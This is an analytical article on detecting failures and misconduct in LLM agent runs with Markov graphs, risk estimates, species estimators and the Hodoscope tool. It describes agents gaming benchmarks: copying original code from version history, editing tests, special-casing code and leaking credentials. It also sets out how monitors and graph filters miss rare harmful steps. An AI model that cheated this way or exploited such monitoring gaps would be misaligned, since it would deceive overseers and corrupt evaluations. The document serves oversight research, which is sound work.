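Statistical theory says when a rare step should count against a run. Suppose successful and failed runs each follow their own Markov chain on the same states. The best evidence from a step is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities in the two chains,

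log₂ [P_fail(a | q) / P_success(a | q)].

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more failures than the likelihood ratio test at the same rate of false alarms. If agents submit straight after an edit 20% of the time in failed runs and 5% of the time in successful ones, that step gives log₂(20/5) = 2 bits of evidence for failure. A step with a probability of 0.1% in both groups has about 10 bits of surprise but gives no evidence either way. But a builder needs examples of the bad behavior to use the ratio, and a reviewer looking for an unknown kind of misconduct has none.

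### How well the features predict failure

Cho and colleagues' predictor uses more than surprise. For each run, it computes the average and highest surprise, the lowest transition probability, the share of very surprising steps, and the change in surprise between the two halves of the run. It also records how often the agent visited each state, how long its messages were, and how often errors occurred. A classifier learns from runs with known outcomes which of these features are associated with failure.

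On runs held back from training, the AUROC was 0.941 for the telecom help desk, 0.903 for web browsing in WebArena and 0.799 for SWE-agent. The lowest was 0.703, on a synthetic set of coding runs. These are good results for features that take almost no time to compute, but they don't come from surprise alone. In a separate comparison on SWE-agent, the AUROC was 0.452 for a score based only on the surprise of transitions, 0.626 for a likelihood-ratio test and 0.813 for the state-by-state features.

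Some of the strongest features also describe ordinary competence. SWE-agent's runs were more likely to succeed if they reached "submit" and less likely to succeed if they made many editing errors. The same feature can also be linked to failure on one task and success on another. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, whereas in WebArena the successful runs looped more.

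Only one of the study's datasets, *ATBench* (2026), has safety labels. It contains synthesized agent traces, many built in matching safe and unsafe versions, with a final human audit. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.894 on this dataset, which is the best evidence in the study that graph features can carry information about safety as well as success.

This evidence is limited, though. About half the runs in the benchmark are unsafe, far more than in most real deployments. The procedure that created the traces may also have left regularities that a classifier can learn. Each run has a single verdict, so the result doesn't show whether the score rises at the harmful step. A simpler model, which mainly used differences between the transitions of safe and unsafe runs, reached only 0.703. Much of the remaining improvement may come from message lengths, error rates or the stronger classifier, none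 of which a reviewer would see in a graph's arrows.

### A monitor that barely beats the base rate

Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that stops SWE-agent early when its path repeats too much or visits too few different states. On average, it flagged a run 32% of the way through. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% were failures, and it flagged 95.5% of all failures. The harmonic mean of these two figures, the F1 score, is 0.904.

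That result is less impressive than it sounds because about 84% of the runs failed. A monitor that flagged every run would catch all the failures, be right 84% of the time and have an F1 of 0.914. The runs that the evaluated monitor flagged were only 1.02 times as likely to fail as runs in general. The published figures also imply that it would have stopped roughly 84% of the successful runs. It would have saved a lot of computation, but stopping runs does that whether or not they would have failed.

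A stricter rule looks more useful. With a higher threshold for repetition, every run the monitor flagged was a failure, although it caught only 11.3% of failures. The original type of monitor did somewhat better on the airline help desk than on SWE-agent, and the runs it flagged there were 1.27 times as likely to fail as the average run. On the retail help desk, it did slightly worse than chance.

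### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

SWE-agent's failures are so common that almost any alarm is right. Unsafe runs usually pose the opposite problem. Consider an invented detector that catches 80% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones, which is plausible for a detector with an AUROC of about 0.9. If a share p of all runs is unsafe, the share of alarms that are right is

0.80p / (0.80p + 0.15(1 − p)).

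If 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe, a corpus of 100,000 runs has 100 unsafe ones. The detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 15% of the other 99,900, which adds 14,985 false alarms. Only 80 of the 15,065 flagged runs are unsafe, or about 0.5%.

| Share of runs that are unsafe | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 1% | 5.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Its AUROC stays the same because AUROC compares one bad run with one good run, regardless of how many of each there are. A score from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what a reviewer will experience with the same detector in practice.

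The alarms are still useful. A reviewer who reads only flagged runs finds an unsafe one about once in 188 runs instead of once in 1,000, which makes the search about five times as efficient. Reviewers can also use the alarms to choose which runs get a slower, more careful check. But an alarm can't justify stopping an agent automatically or accusing it of misconduct. At this base rate, at least half the alarms would be right only if the detector flagged no more than about 0.08% of safe runs while still catching 80% of unsafe ones.

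### The chance of reaching an unsafe state

Surprise is a measure of the step an agent has just taken, but a Markov chain can also be used to look ahead. Someone marks certain states as unsafe, and a program calculates the chance that a run will ever enter one of them. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a use of probabilistic model checking, a set of methods for computing such probabilities exactly from a given chain.

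Let U be the set of unsafe states and x_s the probability of ever reaching U from state s. Then

- x_s = 1 if s is in U;
- x_s = 0 if no path leads from s to U;
- x_s = Σ_t P(s, t) x_t for every other state.

In the last line, the current risk is the average of the risks at the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. There is one equation per state, and a computer can solve the system easily.

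Take a chain with three states: "working", "finished" and "unsafe". From "working", the agent continues working with probability 0.90, finishes with probability 0.08 and enters the unsafe state with probability 0.02. It never leaves the other two states. If x is the risk from "working", then

x = 0.90x + 0.08 · 0 + 0.02 · 1,

so 0.10x = 0.02 and x = 0.20. The risk at each step is only 2%, but one run in five ends badly. The program can also limit the horizon. Within ten steps, the risk is 0.20 · (1 − 0.90¹⁰), or about 13%.

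Lopez-Miguel and colleagues calculated a probability of this kind from one of their chains of hacking runs. After the agent checked which commands it could run as administrator, it had a 0.4 probability of taking over the machine within two steps. The takeover was the hacking agent's goal, but the machine's owner would consider it unsafe. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a person has to mark which states are unsafe.

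The equations are exact, but the chain may be wrong. If all the risk in the three-state example comes from runs that have read a file of credentials, then 20% is too low for those runs and too high for all others. The estimates can also be unreliable when data are sparse. If an agent visited a state with three possible next states 30 times and never moved to the unsafe one, the observed frequency gives a risk of zero at the next step. Adding 1 to each count gives 1/33, or about 3%, but that figure comes entirely from the smoothing rule.

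### AgentGuard

Most checks on agents test whether they follow preset rules. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, argues that such checks leave out what an agent is likely to do next, and proposes a monitor that learns a model of the agent's behavior as it runs. The model is a Markov decision process, which extends a Markov chain by separating the agent's choice of action from the environment's uncertain response. After each update, a model checker recalculates the probabilities selected for monitoring and can alert a person if one crosses a threshold.

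Koohestani applied the monitor to RepairAgent, a program that fixes bugs. In the example, once the agent has formed a hypothesis about a bug, it searches the code with probability 0.75 and looks for similar function calls with probability 0.25. The monitor can estimate the chance of a successful fix, the expected number of cycles until the run ends, and the chance that the agent never writes a fix.

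A developer first has to define the states, the actions and the properties to check. All the properties in the example concern success or cost, so someone would have to add an unsafe state to monitor for harm. The project is a proof of concept and does not measure how many failures or unsafe acts the monitor detects.

### ProbGuard

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to stay safe. An expert must first define the unsafe condition, the facts that matter to it and the transitions that are physically possible. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. The monitor learns a Markov chain over these states from earlier runs and uses it to compute the probability that the robot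 will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

They tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 runs per task to learn each chain.

| Response to predicted risk | Safety threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
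| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping runs at the strictest threshold nearly eliminated unsafe behavior but prevented most of the useful work. The warning is more encouraging because it cut unsafe behavior by about two thirds and kept 80% of the completed tasks.

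The monitor also predicted violations by simulated cars, which ran on conventional driving software instead of a language model. It gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At the lowest threshold, 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its perfect detection rate at that setting is not evidence that it can distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones.

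Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give a formal bound on the error of the predicted probabilities, but 30 runs are too few for it to apply. By their calculation, the driving scenarios need between 185 and 1,016 traces even for the weaker version of the guarantee. The bound also holds only if the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. If the expert leaves out a relevant fact, such as whether a second pan is on the stove, more data won't make up for the omission.

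Cho and colleagues tried the method without such expertise. They used tool names as states and marked the states most strongly associated with failed runs as unsafe. Even with the best of 20 settings for each of five datasets, the method predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.72, compared with 0.70 to 0.94 for their own features. They acknowledge that the original method's strength comes from handwritten conditions. They also tested for task failure instead of harm, so the comparison shows more about how much the method depends on its specification than about how well it detects danger.

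### Trajectory Graph Copilot

*Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Its graph has one node per distinct action and stores the environment's responses on the arrows. A graph neural network sorts the proposed action into one of six categories: no error, illegal, repeated, aimed at the wrong object or place, missing a precondition, or unnecessary. If it predicts an error, the agent gets an explanation and can try again.

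The detector was the most accurate method tested in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered three language models in four simulated environments. With its feedback, agents completed 14.69% more tasks on average. But much less accurate detectors also helped, so some of the gain may come simply from prompting the agent to reconsider.

The detector's accuracy also has to be compared with the base rate. On a travel planning benchmark, it classified 92.75% of GPT-4o-mini's actions correctly. But 92.71% of the model's actions belonged to the "no error" category, so a program that always gave that answer would have done almost as well. In ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, the most common category covered only 54% of the same model's actions and the detector classified 64% correctly, a more meaningful improvement.

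People must first define the error categories and collect labeled runs. Zheng and colleagues had a language model propose the labels by comparing actions with the milestones of each task, then corrected them with rules. The categories cover only progress towards the goal, so if a user asks an agent to send someone's private files to a stranger and it does so without wasted steps, every action is correctly labeled "no error".

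## How rare deviations drop out of a graph

A score such as surprise can single out a rare step only if the graph still contains that step, and often it doesn't. The log may never have recorded the step. The abstraction function may have given it the same label as an ordinary step. A filter may have removed its arrow as too infrequent. Or the graph may show the step but not the much earlier one that made it dangerous. Cases A, B and C of the worked example illustrate the last three losses, and each needs a different fix.

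### Acts that never reach the log

Suppose a coding agent writes and runs a script that deletes a directory. If the log records only the command that started the script, the trace contains no deletion to label. Detecting the deletion requires something outside the graph, such as a separate record of every change to the file system.

Whole runs can go missing too. Jyu and colleagues started from 4,000 coding runs, but 27 left empty traces. All but one of those came from a single pairing, OpenHands with DeepSeek-R1, which lost about 5% of its runs. The missing runs are therefore not a random sample, and a reviewer can't assume they resemble the rest.

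Researchers also leave material out on purpose. *Divergent Paths* discards tasks on which the agent always succeeded or always failed, because they can't show what separates success from failure. That suits its aim, but it would remove any task on which an agent cheats successfully every time. In its function-calling benchmark, the study also cuts off every text after 8,000 characters, so a long command could lose a harmful ending.

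### Case A: one label for two acts

In case A, six runs edit the test file instead of the program, and the label "edit" covers both. Nguyen, Isahagian and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing Process Traces for Analysis Tasks*, proved a general result about this kind of loss. The edit distance between two sequences, written ed, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If p and q are traces and f replaces every step with a coarser label, then

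ed(p, q) ≥ ed(f(p), f(q)).

Relabeling the actions in two runs can make the runs look more alike but never less, because any series of changes that turns one run into the other still works after relabeling, and some of the changes may become unnecessary. For example, an honest run (read, edit program, test, submit) and a dishonest one (read, edit test file, test, submit) differ by one substitution, and labeling both edits "edit" reduces that distance to zero.

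Nguyen and colleagues wanted this property because they search for similar business traces, and a search on the coarser labels then can't miss a match. It is a drawback for a reviewer who is looking for differences. The guarantee can fail if the summary also collapses repeated labels. The sequences "edit, edit, edit" and "edit, test, edit" differ by one step, but collapsing shortens the first to "edit", which differs from the second by two. Such increases affected at most 0.014% of more than 177,000 pairs of traces from a chip factory when the team used its own method of grouping labels.

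Adding the seventh label suggested earlier, "edit test file", increases the maximum size of the graph from 6 nodes and 36 arrows to 7 nodes and 49 arrows. If no ordinary run edits a test file, the new node contains exactly six runs, and a reviewer who opens it finds the misconduct.

But programmers often add tests when they fix a bug. If 200 ordinary runs do so, the node holds 206 runs and the six are hard to find again. The six differ from the others because the agent submits without ever having changed the program. To show this, each state must also record whether the agent has changed the program yet. Every label then gets two nodes, except "edit program", which needs only one because the program has always been changed by then. The graph now has up to 13 nodes and 91 arrows, and the six runs are the ones that reach "submit, program unchanged". A run in which the agent made even a trivial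 change to the program would not reach that node.

### Case B: an arrow that occurs once

The full directly-follows graph includes case B as an arrow from "read" to "delete" with a count of 1. This arrow disappears when the builder simplifies the graph.

Cho and colleagues drop every transition that occurs exactly once, unless it is the only way out of its state. "Read" has other ways out, so they remove the arrow from "read" to "delete". The "delete" node stays because some ordinary runs delete temporary files, and the finished graph shows only those ordinary routes into it. They count occurrences rather than runs, so the arrow would have stayed if the agent had deleted two directories this way in the same run.

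Replay fitness barely falls when the graph loses a rare deviation. If the other 999 of 1,000 runs replay perfectly, even cutting this run's fitness to zero would lower the average only to 0.999, the figure Cho and colleagues report for SWE-agent. A score that high is therefore no evidence that the graph contains the one run that matters.

Other designs lose rare behavior when they form the states. A cluster in *Divergent Paths* needs at least five steps, so the deletion in case B would probably end up in the outlier state with every other odd step in the task, harmless or not. The six edits in case A could form a separate state only if at least five of them came from the same task. The three web requests in case C are too few to form one. The study's diagram marks outlier states in gray with a purple outline, so a reviewer can still see how many runs pass through them.

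*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses old traces to repair an agent's prompt. The method builds a workflow graph from many runs, compares the wording of good and bad outputs at each node, and ranks the differences with a decision tree. A language model then writes corrections into the prompt. Across four benchmarks and three budgets, the method raised scores by an average of 12.4 percentage points over the unmodified agents.

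David and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that controls access to protected resources. The agent is prompted to reject users who are "unauthorized and untrusted", which could mean users with either fault or only users with both. The team asked the agent 100 times about Trudy, an authorized but untrusted user, and got 98 valid runs. The answers formed one cluster of 58 runs, one of 37, and three of one run each. The team treated the three single-run clusters as negligible.

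Leaving out rare answers makes sense for repairing a prompt, since a single odd answer can't support a general rule. An overseer should be more concerned about leaving 3% of access decisions unread, particularly decisions that resemble neither of the agent's two usual answers. Only the illustration used this clustering. The benchmark experiments didn't need it because every run had a known result.

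Graphectory Viewer lets the reviewer control the filter. It draws a diagram of how runs flow from phase to phase, with a slider that hides flows below a chosen size. Other controls limit the number of transitions shown or switch off whole phases, and in the graph of a single run the reviewer can hide commands that carry little information. This is the mildest of these losses because the data stay in the tool. Moving the slider back restores the hidden flows, but the reviewer must first suspect that something is missing.

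Case B is the easiest to repair. A graph with six labels can have at most 36 arrows, so the builder can keep them all. With more labels, a builder who wants a clean diagram can list the removed arrows beside it, each with a link to its run. Replaying the original corpus on the filtered graph can produce much the same list, since it will flag runs that no longer fit, including the one in case B.

### Why builders filter anyway

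One argument for filtering is that a label with only a few occurrences provides too little evidence of how it relates to other labels. *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* describes this as the usual assumption, but focuses on the opposite problem of "chaotic" activities, which are frequent and complicate discovery. They come between steps that would otherwise be adjacent, which lowers the counts on the arrows connecting those steps. The paper's method removes these activities from the log. For a coding agent, web lookups could well be one of them, and removing "web" would also remove the decisive step in case C.

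Rare sequences can also make the whole model less precise. *Discovering Relaxed Sound Workflow Nets using Integer Linear Programming* (2017) discusses a miner that guarantees perfect replay of every trace. In its example, this guarantee significantly reduces precision once the log contains an infrequent sequence. The paper argues for giving up perfect replay in such cases and uses trace frequency to decide what to ignore.

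The most practical reason is that people can't read a diagram with hundreds or thousands of arrows, which real business processes often produce. *Generalization in Automated Process Discovery* (2022) describes a simple filter. For |L| traces, |Σ| labels and a chosen noise level ε between 0 and 1, it keeps an arrow only if its count is larger than

ε · |L| / |Σ|.

With 1,000 runs, six labels and ε = 0.05, the threshold is 8.3, so every arrow that occurs eight or fewer times is removed. To keep the arrow in case B, the analyst would have to set ε below 0.006. The paper uses a less strict version that accounts for how often the two labels occur.

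Filtering can also change the meaning of what remains. Van der Aalst, whose *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (2019) is about the limitations of directly-follows graphs, has pointed out that when a filter removes a whole label, some of the remaining arrows no longer mean "directly follows". In ten of the 100 coding runs in the earlier corpus, the agent submitted an untested patch. If a filter removes the label "test" and joins the steps on either side, all 100 runs go from "edit" to "submit", as if the agent never tested anything. If the filter instead removes the infrequent arrow from "edit" to "submit", the agent seems to test every patch before submitting it.

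### Case C: the step that came long before

A frequency filter removes nothing from the three runs in case C, because every pair of adjacent steps is common. But each state holds only the latest label, so when the agent sends the credentials out in a web request, the current state doesn't show that it had read them.

A builder could let each state hold several recent labels. If 20 ordinary steps lie between the reading and the sending, a state has to span 22 labels to include both. With six labels to choose from, there are 6²², or about 1.3 × 10¹⁷, possible states. A real corpus contains far fewer, but nearly every step would still get its own node.

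A little extra context can make a graph much larger and reduce its fit to new traces. Cho and colleagues tried k-tails, which takes its context from later labels, on AgentNet, a collection of desktop tasks. Raising k from 1 to 2 increased the graph from 25 states to 1,544 and lowered its fitness on new traces from 0.996 to 0.861.

The history summary suggested earlier produces a much smaller graph if it records only whether the agent has read the credentials yet. If that step has its own label, the graph has at most 13 nodes and 91 arrows, as in case A, and a web request made after reading the credentials has its own node. Another option is to leave the states unchanged and add eventually-follows arrows. With seven labels, this requires up to 49 extra arrows, including one from "read credentials" to "web".

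Both repairs require someone to think of credentials beforehand, and they work well only if ordinary runs rarely take the same steps as the leaking runs. Suppose 50 ordinary runs read the credentials to log in to a database, and 20 of those later look up documentation on the web. The web node then holds those 20 runs and the 3 leaks, and the reviewer needs the web addresses to tell them apart.

### What the repairs cost together

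| Case | Cause of the loss | Repair | Most nodes | Most arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | – | – | 6 | 36 |
| A | Merging | Separate label for editing test files | 7 | 49 |
| A, if ordinary runs also edit tests | Merging and lost history | The same label, plus whether the program has changed | 13 | 91 |
| B | Filtering | Keep arrows that occur once | 6 | 36 |
| C | Lost history | Label for reading credentials, plus whether this has happened | 13 | 91 |

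A graph that records both facts has up to 28 nodes and still fits on a page, but each additional fact roughly doubles that number.

The repairs also interfere with one another, because adding nodes spreads the same runs over more arrows. In case C, the three runs might reach the new web node from three different states, one after reading, one after editing and one after testing. Each arrow would then occur only once, and the rule that Cho and colleagues use would delete all three, leaving the node with no arrow into it. Similarly, in case A, an arrow that only the six runs take, once each, has a count of at most six, which is below the threshold of 8.3. Splitting states therefore helps only if the builder also relaxes the filter.

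### How many runs it takes to see a rare step

Even with perfect labels and no filter, a graph can show only what happened in the corpus. Suppose an agent's full behavior contains r transitions, and each occurs in a given run with probability at least p. The chance that N independent runs all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − p)^N, which is no more than e^(−Np). The chance of missing at least one of the r transitions is at most r times that. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

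N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p.

Cho and colleagues use this bound to estimate how many traces their graphs need. For SWE-agent, with 51 transitions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the bound is 6.93, so about 693 runs are enough if every transition occurs in at least 1% of runs.

However, their proof doesn't account for their filter. The proof counts a transition as observed if it appears once in the corpus, but the program deletes transitions that appear only once. With 693 runs, if no transition occurs twice in the same run, the same reasoning guarantees only that the chance of losing at least one transition is below 39%, not 5%. The last column of the table gives the number of runs needed for every transition to appear in at least two runs.

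| Rarest transition occurs in | Runs needed to see all 51 once | Runs needed to see all 51 twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 693 | 920 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 6,930 | 9,250 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 69,300 | 92,600 |

*Approximate figures, for a 95% chance of success.*

The runs also have to be independent. Cho and colleagues found that dependence between traces raises the number of traces needed by about 11% on average. Not knowing p is a bigger problem. Some of SWE-agent's commands first appeared only after about 1,200 traces. A command that occurs in 1% of runs has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of first appearing that late, so some of the agent's behavior must be rarer than the 1% used in the calculation.

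If the agent in Case B deletes a directory straight after reading it in 1 run out of 1,000 on average, a corpus of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no such deletion, a 37% chance of containing exactly one, and a 26% chance of containing more. An unfiltered graph would therefore show the arrow from reading to deleting 63% of the time, but a graph that omits transitions seen once would show it only 26% of the time.

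Reviewers often face the reverse question of how common an act could be if nobody has seen it. Setting r = 1 and δ = 0.05 in the bound gives ln 20, or about 3. This is the *rule of three*: if an event never occurs in N runs, its true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. After 1,000 runs without a leak, the agent could still be leaking data in 0.3% of runs, or 3,000 of the next million. The reviewer needs 30,000 runs without a leak to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000.

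The 3/N rule assumes that the reviewer would have noticed the event. If the graph hides arrows that occur only once, a missing arrow may mean the event happened once, and the limit rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N. If the graph can't show the event at all, as with the leaks in case C and the original six labels, not finding it sets no limit on its rate.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to an event that someone has already named. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how much behavior of any kind remains unseen, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Let n be the number of observations and f₁ the number of kinds that occur exactly once among them. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

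f₁ / n.

This is because any of the n observations, had it come last, would have been new only if it was the only one of its kind, and f₁ of them are.

Of Trudy's 98 runs, three each gave an answer that no other run gave. The estimated chance that the next run would produce a new kind of answer is therefore 3/98, or about 3%. If an analyst discards those three runs as negligible before making the estimate, the result is zero. Filters that delete single occurrences also delete the evidence that the sample is incomplete, so the graph's builder should make this estimate before filtering.

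Ecologists have a similar problem when they use a limited sample to estimate how many species live in a forest. Kabierski, Richter and Weidlich (2024) apply the ecologists' estimators to event logs in *Addressing the Log Representativeness Problem using Species Discovery*. They argue that a log can be representative only with respect to a particular question. This matters here because a "species" can be a label, a pair of adjacent labels or a whole path.

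Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, set out the formulas. Let S be the number of kinds observed and f₂ the number that occur exactly twice. The Chao1 estimator puts the total number of kinds, including unseen ones, at

S + f₁² / (2f₂),

or S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 if f₂ is zero. *Completeness* is S divided by this estimate. *Coverage* is the estimated probability that the next observation belongs to a kind already seen, and refines the Good–Turing formula slightly:

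1 − (f₁/n) · (1 − 2f₂ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)).

The paper's example is the sequence A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E. The formulas give very different results for its labels than for its pairs of adjacent labels.

| Kind | Observations | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total | Completeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 83% | 82% |
| Pair of adjacent labels | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 25 | 28% | 28% |

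Nine events are too few for a reliable estimate, but the same thing happens in large corpora. In the SWE-agent dataset, Cho and colleagues found that 82% of the 2,000 runs had a sequence of labels that no other run had. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next run has an 82% chance of taking a new path, so an alarm for new paths would go off on most runs. In WebArena, where runs are much shorter, only 3.8% of runs took a unique path.

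*SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) offers a free library that implements these estimators. It calculates completeness and coverage for labels, adjacent pairs, longer sequences, whole paths or any other unit the user defines, and estimates how much more data a log needs to reach a target completeness. Imenkamp and colleagues use coverage to decide how many recent events to analyze in a live stream, so that the window can grow when a process becomes more varied. A team that monitors agents could adjust its window in the same way after changing a model or a prompt.

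Imenkamp and colleagues note that the estimators assume a finite number of kinds, all of which would eventually recur. A logging error that happens once is counted as a new kind and can keep completeness below 100% forever. Coverage recovers as the sample grows, so they prefer it when errors are likely. In a small sample, f₁ can also be zero by luck, and both measures are then 100% even though kinds are missing. Chao1 generally gives only a lower bound on the true number of kinds.

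Even at 99.99% coverage, about 100 steps in a million belong to unseen kinds. More importantly, the estimators count only the kinds that the labels can express. With the original six labels, cases A and C add no new labels or pairs of labels, so a corpus containing all nine of those runs could still have 100% coverage.

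## Finding unusual behavior by comparing groups and sampling runs

Rarity alone is a poor guide to misconduct, so a reviewer can instead split the runs into groups, for example by model or by task, and look for whatever one group does much more often than the others. Zhong and colleagues built a tool called Hodoscope to do this. They expect misconduct to be more common in some groups than in others, because a model that has learned a trick will use it more than a model that hasn't, and a loophole in one benchmark will lead a model to take actions it rarely takes elsewhere.

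Hodoscope only shows the differences, and a person decides which are bad. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* favors human judgment over automated monitors for new kinds of cheating, because the monitors often accepted a cheating agent's sophisticated excuses.

### How Hodoscope works

First, a language model summarizes each action (one tool call and its result) in two short lines: what the agent did and why it seems to have done it. The model is instructed to record whether the action failed and to leave out project details such as file and library names, which could make actions cluster by project instead of by kind of behavior. For example, looking at lines 360 to 380 of a Django file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", with the purpose of inspecting the surrounding logic.

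An embedding model then turns every summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and an algorithm called t-SNE places the actions on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. Hodoscope copies points from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, so that a large group doesn't dominate the map. It discards the copies once the map is finished.

Next, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group fills each part of the map. It places a small bell-shaped bump on every action in a group and averages the bumps, which gives a smooth density f̂_g for group g. With K groups, the density difference at a point p is

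Δ_g(p) = f̂_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{g′ ≠ g} f̂_{g′}(p).

The second term is the average density of the other groups. If three groups have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at a given point, the difference for the first group is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The viewer colors such regions red, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the original action or move backward and forward through its trace.

Hodoscope can also rank a group's actions for review. The list begins with the action that has the highest density difference. After that, the next action is always the one with the highest score,

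score(i) = w(Δ_g(x_i)) · min_{j ∈ S} ‖x_i − x_j‖,

where x_i is the action's position on the map and S is the set of actions already on the list. The weight w rescales positive differences to between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones to between 0 and 0.1. The other factor is the distance to the nearest action already listed. An action with weight 1 at a distance of 0.1 scores only 0.1, while an action with weight 0.5 at a distance of 2 scores 1.0 and goes first. The list therefore moves from one distinctive region to another instead of repeating the same trick.

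Most of the cost comes from the summaries, because each one needs a call to a language model. One set of 11,855 actions cost about $35, so a million similar actions would cost about $3,000.

### The loophole in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real software project and asks an agent to write it again. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it and saw a cluster of actions that read the project's version history. MiniMax-M2.5 was heavily overrepresented in that cluster. The history still contained the original code, and the model was copying it.

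OpenHands, which had published the runs, then gave agents a copy of each project without its history. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports the scores and running times before and after the change.

| Model | Score | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% → 18.8% | 376 → 1,404 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% → 12.5% | 826 → 2,947 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% → 50.0% | 838 → 1,079 |
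| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% → 18.8% | 1,411 → 1,033 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% → 6.2% | 2,314 → 2,921 |

The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is strong because its score fell by 31.2 percentage points, it took almost four times as long, and its traces show the copying. The table alone is weaker evidence about the other models. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so they seem to come from 16 tasks. A drop of 12.5 points is then only two tasks, which could be chance variation between two sets of runs. DeepSeek's model got faster after the fix, which would be surprising if it had relied on a shortcut.

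This is the best example so far of a summary of many runs exposing misconduct that nobody had described beforehand. In response, OpenHands corrected the benchmark and its published scores.

### Two known problems found again

Zhong and colleagues also tested Hodoscope on two known problems. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. Separate clusters appeared for changing tests, adding special cases to the program and keeping hidden variables to satisfy the tests.

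The other problem was that the developers of the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 had tested it on SWE-bench with outdated software images that exposed later bug fixes in the version history. Compared with four other models, iQuest showed a distinct cluster of commands for reading that history, although those commands made up only 2.0% of its actions.

Each of the three investigations took the reviewer less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. However, the reviewers were the researchers themselves, and two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like. A reviewer who had never seen the benchmark might need longer.

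Reviewers can also add what they find to an automated judge's prompt. The team took six examples of cheating from the map and added them to a prompt for detecting cheating on ImpossibleBench. This raised the AUROC from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.679 to 0.712 for GPT-4.1. But it lowered the AUROC of a much better judge, GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort, from 0.967 to 0.926. At a false alarm rate of 5%, that judge's detection rate fell from 86% to 58%. The team suspects that the examples made it focus too narrowly on those tricks.

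### How much reading it saves

To measure the effort more carefully, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first bad one. They repeated this ten times for each testbed, using a random half of each group's actions and a new map every time. They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
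|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker language and embedding models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| *Bad actions in the target group* | *17.3%* | *1.1%* | *3.3%* |

*Average position of the first bad action. The last row gives the share of bad actions in the full data.*

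Hodoscope reached a bad action within about four actions on every testbed, 6 to 23 times sooner than reading actions at random. The summaries mattered most for iQuest, and the choice of language model made little difference.

Surprisingly, the second row shows that on Commit0 and iQuest, the method did almost as well when it ignored the other groups and started with the densest parts of the target group's own map. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where bad actions were rarest. The table is therefore good evidence for the method as a whole, but weaker evidence for the value of comparing groups.

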